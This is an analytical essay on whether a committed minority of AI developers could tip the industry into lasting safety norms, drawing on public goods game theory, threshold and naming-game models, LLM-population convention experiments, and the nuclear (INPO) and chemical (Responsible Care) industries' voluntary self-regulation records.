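# Can a committed minority tip AI developers into a safety norm? Critical mass and hysteresis in theory and in the industry's record

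## Safety as a public good among rival AI developers

A safety norm among companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence is a costly safety practice that they expect of one another, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release. Economists treat the benefits of such a practice as a public good, meaning that people enjoy them whether or not they helped provide them. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because each party would rather let the others provide them. In some theoretical models, an industry can settle into either of two lasting states, one where nearly every company complies and one where nearly none does. In those models, a committed minority of companies that comply regardless of the disadvantage to themselves can sometimes move the rest from noncompliance to compliance. Whether that could happen in AI depends first on who benefits from safety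 and on how those benefits grow as more companies comply.

Suppose there are six AI developers of roughly equal strength, and one decides to hold each new model back for two months while outside specialists test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The tests cost money, and the delay probably costs more, since five competitors can release models in the meantime. The developer that paid for the tests gets some of the benefit, because customers may trust its products more and it runs less risk of a lawsuit. But if the tests prevent a disaster, they also prevent a public backlash against the whole industry, and the other five benefit from that without having tested anything. Should a second developer follow, and how many would have to follow before the rest found it worthwhile?

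### The public goods game

The standard model of this situation is the public goods game, which economists also run in laboratories with volunteers and small sums. Each player has one token and chooses, without knowing what the others will do, whether to contribute it to a common pot or defect by keeping it. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number r, the synergy factor, and splits the result equally among all the players, including defectors.

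Suppose there are five players, each with a token worth 1, and the multiplier r is 3. If all five contribute, the pot of 5 becomes 15 and each player gets back 3, a gain of 2. If nobody contributes, nobody gains anything. If four contribute and one defects, the pot of 4 becomes 12 and all five players receive 2.4. Each contributor then gains 1.4, while the defector gains 2.4, which is more than the 2 it would have gained by contributing.

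| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more than contributing in every row, because each token contributed becomes 3 and is split equally among five players, so the contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. In a group of n players with a multiplier of r, the contributor gets back r/n per token, so defecting earns more whenever r/n is below 1. The group as a whole receives r per token, so everyone contributing beats everyone defecting whenever r is above 1. When 1 < r < n, each player does best by defecting, but they all end up poorer if they all defect. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, derive the same range and write ξ for r/n, which is 0.6 here.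 Among six developers, r would have to exceed 6 before a developer earned more by contributing than by defecting.

In this basic game, a committed minority cannot give the others a reason to join. Contributing leaves a developer 0.4 worse off however many others contribute, so there is no number of contributors beyond which the rest would follow out of self-interest. Two contributors out of five still make everyone better off than if nobody contributed, gaining 0.2 each and giving the other three 1.2 each.

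### What developers put in, and what comes back

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early account of how this applies to AI companies. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote it. In their terms, a developer cooperates, or contributes, if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which means testing its systems, studying their likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon one that fails. It defects if it lets this investment fall below that level. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, adds that cooperating developers still compete in everything else.

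A careful company therefore gives up money, time, and the revenue from products it chooses not to build. Its largest loss may be the advantage of being first to market. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage does not always exist, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When being first is worth little, companies also have little reason to cut corners to get there, and Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

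Rival AI developers share several benefits from safety. One is fewer accidents. Another is public trust, which one company can lose for all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a single disaster could shrink or even collapse the whole industry, so preventing it protects every firm's profits. A third is lighter regulation, because governments that see harmful products tend to write burdensome rules for the whole industry.

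Still, most of the benefit may never reach the developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a developer that slows down for safety as putting itself at a direct competitive disadvantage while society at large benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reason to prevent them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same pattern in preparations for when prevention fails. The burden falls on whoever slows development or keeps emergency capacity on standby, while the benefits are spread thinly over many.

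The value of r counts only the benefits that return to the players. If a dollar spent on testing saves society ten dollars but returns only eighty cents in total to the six developers, r is 0.8. The developers then face no dilemma, because they prefer general defection to general compliance, however bad defection is for everyone else. No minority can lead them to a state they would all like better, because none exists. Askell and colleagues likewise say that low safety is a collective action problem for producers only if it is also bad for the producers. They believe that many AI companies would like safer development than competition allows. Whether this is true depends on the companies' actual preferences, which the theory cannot establish.

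### Additive, threshold and weakest-link goods

The basic game also assumes that every token adds the same amount to the pot. *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (2010) notes that most public goods models assume this, though the actual relation between contributions and benefits is closer to an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The additive assumption is reasonable for some safety practices. If each developer's testing prevents its own share of the industry's minor accidents, six developers that test prevent about six times as many accidents as one.

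A threshold good is an extreme version of the S-curve. Nothing appears until enough players contribute, and further contributions add nothing. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) shows that in games of this form, a player gains by contributing only if that contribution completes the threshold. Suppose testing costs a supplier 1, and big customers will start to insist on safety tests once three of five suppliers offer them, which is worth 2 to every supplier. The first supplier to test alone loses 1, and so does a second. The third gains 2 at a cost of 1. A fourth would receive the 2 without testing, so testing would only cost it 1.

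The game has two equilibria, one with no contributors and one with exactly three. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* notes that in such games contributors can persist once they are established but cannot spread when they are rare. Two suppliers committed to testing change that, because any of the remaining three then gains by becoming the third. Each would gain more if another did it, so there may be some waiting. A minority can therefore matter a great deal, provided it brings the count to just below the threshold and the others know where the threshold is. In experiments with climate threshold games that Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Nobody knows how many AI developers would have to test their models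 before customers or governments changed their behaviour.

With a weakest-link good, the least careful player sets the level for all. If any one of six developers releases a model that can help start a pandemic, the care of the other five does not protect them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that players undersupply such goods less than they undersupply additive ones, because a player who tries to free ride lowers the level for everyone, including himself or herself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on volunteers and found that it held up well.

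*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. The loosest choice determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, but looser restrictions also make a player's technology stronger in the contest that follows. Anyone more careful than the loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all choose the same level, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels are sustainable. Maximum recklessness is always one of them. The danger also depends on how much a small advantage in strength improves the chance of winning. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a player twice as strong as its only rival wins two times in three; if it is proportional to the cube of strength, that player wins eight times in nine. When small advantages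 matter enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if everyone fears the catastrophe far more than they value the prize.

One of Polborn's less gloomy results for an industry of six is that extra competitors make developers more cautious as long as the prize is small relative to the catastrophe, because each developer then gains less from a slight edge. The worst case is a race between two. But a careful minority has no influence in this game unless it can change what the most reckless developer does.

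The kind of public good a safety practice supplies depends partly on which harm is considered. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify shared testing standards as an aggregate-effort good and basic safeguards in every country as a weakest-link good. They classify breakthroughs in safety research as what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where the single greatest effort serves everyone. A minority of one is therefore enough if the breakthrough is published, but the best-shot category is a much weaker guide to practices that every developer has to keep paying for.

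### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The two tables below use two-player games to show the difference between a good that a minority can tip and one that it cannot. With two developers and r = 1.5, the public goods game is the prisoner's dilemma; *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes the public goods game as the extension of that dilemma to groups. Each cell gives the row player's gain first.

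| Prisoner's dilemma | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **A defects** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Developer A does better by defecting in either column. If the good instead requires both contributions, it is worth 1.5 to each developer when both contribute their 1, and nothing otherwise. This game is called a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together.

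| Stag hunt | B contributes | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing is now A's best reply if B contributes, and defecting is A's best reply if B defects. Mutual contribution and mutual defection are therefore both self-sustaining, and A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. Askell and colleagues compare the expected values. If A thinks B will contribute with probability p, contributing in the stag hunt has an expected value of 0.5p − (1 − p), against 0 for defecting, so A should contribute when p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by 0.25 at every value of p, so trust alone does not give A a reason to contribute.

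Their paper lists five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a part of this calculation. One is trust, which is p. The others are a larger gain when both contribute, a smaller loss from contributing alone, a smaller gain from defecting while the other contributes, and a worse outcome when both defect. For example, if A stood to lose only 0.5 by contributing alone, A would need just an even chance that B would contribute too. They also point out that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a player who expects retaliation gains less from defecting.

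Researchers disagree about which payoff table describes AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that developing artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, because racing raises risks that fall on the racer too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that the answer depends on how high the risk is, and so could change. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance, and running too far ahead of safety knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold to a slower pace. In an intermediate range both patterns are possible, as in a stag hunt, and a push from one to the other could have a lasting effect only in this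 range.

### Water below its freezing point

Water at −10 °C can be liquid or solid, depending on its past. Clean water cooled to that temperature can stay liquid for a long time, but it freezes quickly if someone drops in a crystal of ice. Ice warmed from −20 °C to −10 °C stays ice. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The existence of two stable states under the same conditions is bistability, though strictly the cold liquid is only metastable, meaning that it lasts until a large enough disturbance comes along. Reversing the cause also does not always reverse the change. Once the water has frozen at −10 °C, warming it back to −5 °C will not melt it, even though it was liquid at −5 °C while it was cooling.

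Water can stay liquid below freezing because very small ice crystals tend to melt before they can grow. At these temperatures molecules have less energy in a crystal than in the liquid, but forming the boundary between ice and liquid takes energy, and a tiny crystal is mostly boundary. A crystal therefore melts unless it exceeds a critical size, beyond which it grows until the water has frozen. Sanz, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation*, measured that size by placing balls of ice in simulated cold water. The ball needed about 8,000 molecules at about 15 degrees below the melting point, but only about 600 at 35 degrees below. They estimated that at less than 20 degrees below melting, all the water on Earth would not produce one crystal of the critical size by chance in the age of the universe, so any freezing there must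 start from an impurity or a surface.

In this comparison, ice stands for general compliance, and the seed, or nucleus, for a group of contributors large enough to start the change. Colder water needs a smaller seed to freeze. Likewise, the more developers gain from complying once others comply, the smaller the group that could set off general compliance. The comparison fails for the basic public goods game, where contributing never becomes more attractive as others join. For the comparison to hold, the game needs a threshold or something else that makes defection less advantageous as contributors multiply, such as the fines on defectors that Hintze and Adami add.

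An industry in which nearly everyone skips a safety practice may be locked into defection, even though it could sustain compliance if it ever got there. Or compliance may not be worthwhile for a developer even when everyone else complies, in which case no committed minority of any size could tip the industry into a lasting norm. The two cases look the same until somebody measures developers' incentives, or a group starts complying and somebody tracks whether others follow.

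## How committed minorities overturn conventions: models and experiments since 1978

Social scientists have often had a small group adopt a new behaviour and tracked whether others followed. The behaviour was usually something like choosing a name, which is much easier to study than a safety practice. Much of the theory goes back to 1978, when the sociologist Mark Granovetter published his threshold model of collective behaviour. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) cites Granovetter's model as one of the works that established mathematical modelling in social science.

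### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

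Now suppose that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window and nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold in the crowd has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot has shrunk from 100 people to one. Somebody who saw only the outcomes would probably think the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful.

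In this model, a committed minority is a group of people with a threshold of 0. One more of them would be enough to restart the stalled riot. If anyone else decides to riot regardless, there are two rioters, the people with a threshold of 2 join them, and the riot again grows to 100. But if the other 99 people all had a threshold of 30, it would take 30 committed rioters to set them off. The number of committed rioters needed depends on how thresholds vary across the crowd, and outsiders usually can't observe thresholds. A developer that would test its models if two rivals did has a threshold of 2, but until two rivals do, it behaves exactly like a developer that would never test.

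### The naming game

People who join Granovetter's riot never leave it. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, point out that this suits decisions in which people have invested something, but not opinions that they can easily change back. They used a model called the naming game, in which simulated people, or agents, come to agree on a name for something. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows, and the game repeats these steps:

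1. The computer picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker says a name from its list, choosing at random if there are several.
3. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

Suppose everyone uses the name B, except for a few committed agents who always say A. An ordinary agent that hears A from one of them now has both names. It then keeps only the name it hears next. When only 5% of agents are committed, nearly everything an agent hears is B, so most of those that pick up A soon lose it. A larger committed group keeps more agents holding both names, and these agents help spread A because they say it half the time.

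Xie and colleagues calculated that, in a very large population, B disappears once the committed share exceeds 9.789%. Just below that threshold, about 65% of the population still knows only B.

When the committed minority is below the threshold, the population can still flip by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the population's size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the size, so a population of a million takes about twice as long as a population of a thousand. Boleslaw Szymanski, one of Xie's co-authors, said in *Minority Rules* (2011), a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release, that a group below 10% would need a time comparable to the age of the universe. This applies to large populations, whereas a few chance meetings could be enough to flip a population of six.

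The naming game also shows hysteresis. Once everyone uses A, it remains the convention even if all the committed agents leave, and bringing B back would take a new group committed to B.

The 10% figure depends on the rules. It falls to about 7% when only the listener updates its list, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, gives a range of 10% to 40% for populations whose members differ in how committed they are.

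### An experiment with volunteers

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a threshold among real people. They recruited 194 volunteers online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of each group and showed them a picture of a face, and both partners typed a name for it at the same time. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. The volunteers didn't know their group's size and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed, but every group soon settled on one name.

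A committed minority in each group then began typing a different name and kept to it until the end. The researchers varied its size between 15% and 35% of the group. In five groups the minority made up 21% or less and failed, with an average of only 6% of the other members using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups it made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted its name. Two of the groups differed by a single committed member, and the minority succeeded only in the one with the extra member.

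Ye and Zino describe these committed members as computer bots, but Centola and colleagues call them confederates, the usual term for people who secretly work for an experimenter. The result should be the same either way, because the volunteers could not tell them from other group members.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25%. In their model, each person uses the name they have heard most often in their last twelve interactions. They took twelve from earlier experiments on the same website, so they did not simply fit the model to the result. Still, ten groups are a small sample, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal. The figure is also hard to apply to an industry of six developers, where one committed developer is 17% and two are 33%. Unlike AI developers, the volunteers also all had equal influence.

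### Harmful norms that persist

Neither name in that experiment was better than the other. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied norms that no longer suited the people who followed them. The players' preferences gradually shifted away from the established choice, so each player had to weigh the benefit of switching against the loss from choosing differently from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies.

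To see how such a threshold arises, suppose that switching is worth 4 to a player, but anyone who switches incurs a penalty of 10 times the share of the others who haven't. The player gains by switching once more than 60% of the others have switched. If the multiplier is 20, the threshold is 80%. Andreoni and colleagues let some players set the penalty for nonconformity themselves. These players set it too high, so harmful norms persisted. The players who started a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than the rest. In their column *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni and colleagues also raise the possibility that norms lag behind what people want, a form of hysteresis that could call for outside intervention.

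Ye and Zino give foot-binding in China as a historical example. Families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and a girl with unbound feet had poorer marriage prospects. The Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, but at the beginning of the twentieth century the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still had bound feet. Women in northern and central China began to abandon the practice in the 1910s, and the norm had changed completely about thirty years later.

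### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the critical share range from 0.3% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage for the lowest figure and observational work on gender conventions for the highest. Studies this different probably do not measure quite the same thing, but the threshold can vary widely even within a single model.

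One reason is memory. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, derived a formula for the threshold in Centola's model. Let C be the committed share of the population, and let r be the share of A among all the names that people hear. Committed members always say A. The others say A if it makes up most of the names they remember, which happens with a probability Φ(r). The population is in balance when what people say matches what they hear:

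r = C + (1 − C)Φ(r)

If people remember three names, Φ(r) is the chance that at least two of the three are A, which is 3r² − 2r³. With 5% committed, r settles at about 6%, because hardly anyone hears A twice in three conversations. With 15% committed, r rises from 15% to 20%, 24% and 27% as people's memories fill up with A, and keeps rising until everyone says A. The threshold is C = 1/9, about 11%. Longer memories raise it, as the following values from Wyse and Foxall's formula and Centola and colleagues' simulations show.

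| Names each person remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Anything above 0 |
| 3 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |
| No limit | 50% |

People who remember only one name repeat the last one they heard. Ordinary people then convert one another equally often in both directions, while committed members convert others only from B to A, so the committed members eventually win, however few they are. Someone with a hundred names in memory must hear A many times before it outweighs the old B. Memory length has no obvious equivalent for a company that watches five rivals.

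The threshold also depends on how much people prefer one convention to the other. Centola and colleagues simulated a population in which matching on the old name is worth twice as much as matching on the new one. People in that population switch only when the new name makes up more than two thirds of the names they remember, but a committed minority can succeed. If the new name is worth twice as much, a minority of less than 10% is enough.

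Reluctance to change can help the minority. In Iacopini and colleagues' version of the naming game, agents talk in groups, and a group can agree on a name only if every listener already knows it. Even then, it agrees only with probability β; otherwise its members keep all the names they had. They ran the model on the face-to-face contacts of 327 people at a French high school, recorded by wearable sensors. With β at about one third, a single committed person, or 0.3% of the population, converted everyone in about 95% of the runs. When β was 1, so that groups always agreed when they could, the same person had no success.

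Reluctant agents in this model keep both names, so an agent that has picked up the new name is less likely to lose it in the next conversation, and the name survives long enough to spread. If agents are too reluctant, however, the new name spreads without replacing the old one. In simulations with 3% of agents committed, both names persisted when β was 0.28, while the new one took over completely when β was 0.41. Very small and very large groups favoured the minority more than medium-sized ones did. The simulations used real contacts at a school, but nobody there changed a convention. The mechanism also requires that people can easily keep two conventions in use. That is possible for methods of testing a model, because a developer can know two, but not for the choice of whether to delay a release.

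Real people can be reluctant to switch simply out of inertia. Ye and Zino describe a 2021 experiment with groups of twelve that each included two to four bots. The bots first supported the established option and then switched to an alternative. Some groups followed them quickly, some followed late, and some never did. The players' choices depended on what the others had just done, on their own previous choice, and on whether the alternative was gaining support. A minority that is visibly growing may therefore attract more followers than one of the same size that has stopped growing.

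The threshold also depends on who meets whom and on how long the researcher waits. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) placed ordinary agents at fixed positions in a network, where they copied whatever had recently been most common among their neighbours. Committed agents could move by swapping places with a neighbour. In many of these simulations the committed agents converted everyone if they had enough time, so Shymanski and colleagues measured how long it took. Movement shortened that time more than anything else. Time also matters in Centola's model, where even a committed group of 50% had not converted everyone in a simulated population of 1,000 after 20 rounds.

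### Populations of language models

Large language models can also play the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) built populations of 24 or 48 copies of the same model and paired the copies at random. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, all far weaker than current ones. Each copy chose the letter Q or M, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. Its instructions included a record of its last few rounds.

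The populations reached agreement without any committed members and tended to settle on M, even though single copies with no history chose the two letters about equally often. With Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, all 40 populations settled on M. The preference came from how the copies responded to mixed records of successes and failures, so testing one copy in its first round would not have revealed it.

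Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added copies committed to the other. The table gives the smallest committed group that overturned the convention.

| Model | Population | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
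| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M without any committed members, but switching them from M to Q took ten committed members out of 24. For Llama 2, the committed group had to be a two-thirds majority of the population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model for which the direction made no difference. Each condition had ten runs, or three for Llama 3, and Ashery and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the instructions and the choice of letters. They also do not treat the models as stand-ins for people.

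Even so, the experiment suggests that there is no single critical percentage, because the same population can be easy to move in one direction and very hard to move in the other. If developers tend to go back to skipping a costly test when nobody pushes them to run it, a committed group large enough to end testing may be much too small to start it.

### When following keeps costing

Centola's volunteers earned the most by matching the people around them. When only 20% of a group used the new name, a member who adopted it could expect to lose six cents a round, while one who kept the old name could expect to gain six. Once everyone else had switched, the new name earned ten cents a round and the old one lost ten. The committed minority only had to bring the group past the halfway point, because beyond it members could expect to earn more by using the new name. In the simulations where people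 prefer the old name, this threshold rises to two thirds, but once everyone else has switched, a person who goes back to the old name still matches nobody.

A safety norm may have no such point. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that acting early in a collective action problem often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they share reasons to change. In the basic public goods game, even the last person to contribute would do better not to, so anyone who followed a committed minority could still gain by stopping.

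Several of these researchers limit their claims in ways that matter for AI safety norms. Xie and colleagues recommend their model for cases where people lose little by changing their opinion. Shymanski and colleagues say that theirs leaves out rules backed by sanctions. Footbinding is not a close parallel either, since families that gave it up spared their daughters a painful procedure and, once others had done the same, lost nothing further by it. Games in which contributing remains a sacrifice need separate tests with committed players, and modellers and experimenters have since run them.

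Some parts of a safety norm resemble a naming convention. If customers want to compare test results across developers, each developer gains by reporting them in the format the others use, and a few developers that agree on a format early could well set it for the whole industry. But running the tests, and holding back a model until testing is finished, would still cost each developer money after everyone had adopted the format.

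## Voluntary safety norms in nuclear power and chemicals, 1979 to 2000

Nuclear power and chemical companies in the United States both tried to spread safety practices that keep costing money after everyone has adopted them. Each industry acted after an accident at one company damaged the reputation of all the others. The nuclear companies inspected one another's plants and told every chief executive the results, while the chemical companies mostly assessed themselves.

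### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Rees, gave the first detailed account of how the industry responded. Some of the more than one hundred people Rees interviewed recalled that each utility had operated in isolation before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities saw the careless operators among them as a threat to them all. In December 1979, two months after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its president answers to a board composed mostly of utility chief executives.

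The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its 2011 report describes how INPO's inspections worked by then. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years and spent two weeks there. About a third of them were INPO's own inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Most of the team therefore knew from their own jobs at utilities where a plant might take shortcuts.

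INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public never learned the grades, and at the dinner for all conference guests INPO named only the plants with a 1.

The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, could look at them each year and charged highly rated plants less. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and the insurer's board would soon have discussed ending its coverage.

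### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this system came at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate met the chief executive and Austin privately in April 1986 to express his concern, and in the autumn the grade improved to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. People the company later interviewed also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

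The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter attributes it to six engineers from General Electric whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management without success, then went to the NRC.

INPO had more influence on what happened next. In September 1987 it rated the plant 5 again. In a letter to the board, Pate said the company was blaming the operators for a problem that came from its own senior managers, and he asked for copies to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin wrote on 29 January 1988 that the letter raised no new issues of substance. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In March the company announced that its chief executive would retire, as the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear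 Management Update* (1988) records. Replacement electricity during the shutdown was costing an extra $5 million a month, according to a local newspaper cited by Three Mile Island Alert.

The National Commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after first receiving that grade. Private warnings and embarrassment in front of other executives did not change the plant in that time. The executives left only after the regulator closed the plant.

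INPO's overall effect on safety is hard to measure. According to the National Commission, the industry had far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns by 2010 and had cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also changed after Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society describes the NRC's relationship with the industry in those years as highly adversarial, while POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a campaign group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. INPO was still reviewing plants in 2026, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows. But the NRC has been there throughout, so it is unknown whether the norm would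 have lasted that long without a regulator behind it.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island was the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant.

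Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and required all its members to follow it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but King and Lenox point out that it could do this by using less office paper.

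Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one member of its board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could penalise one another.

King and Lenox thought the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could go wrong if heavy polluters joined to look like everyone else, or if members did less than they promised. But it might still work through peer pressure, shared values and practical advice, as its defenders expected.

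### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox assembled records on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill must be to require emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average of its plants'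 scores, weighted by plant size.

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, focused on chemicals or more polluting than similar firms. After that, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before. For members the change was only about 2 points, which King and Lenox treat as no improvement. One possible explanation is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and the public to companies that had not joined.

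The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members' emissions fell too, so anyone who looked only at members might have credited Responsible Care.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

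Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used records of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of firm that joins. If new rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so it is more likely to join. The rules do not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. If Responsible Care works, emissions in Louisiana should fall after the company joins.

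In an earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution at members' plants relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. In some of their estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7% to 9% compared with those plants. The average plant was reducing this pollution by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of progress. Researchers have judged some other voluntary pollution programmes more favourably, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate over whether such programmes work.

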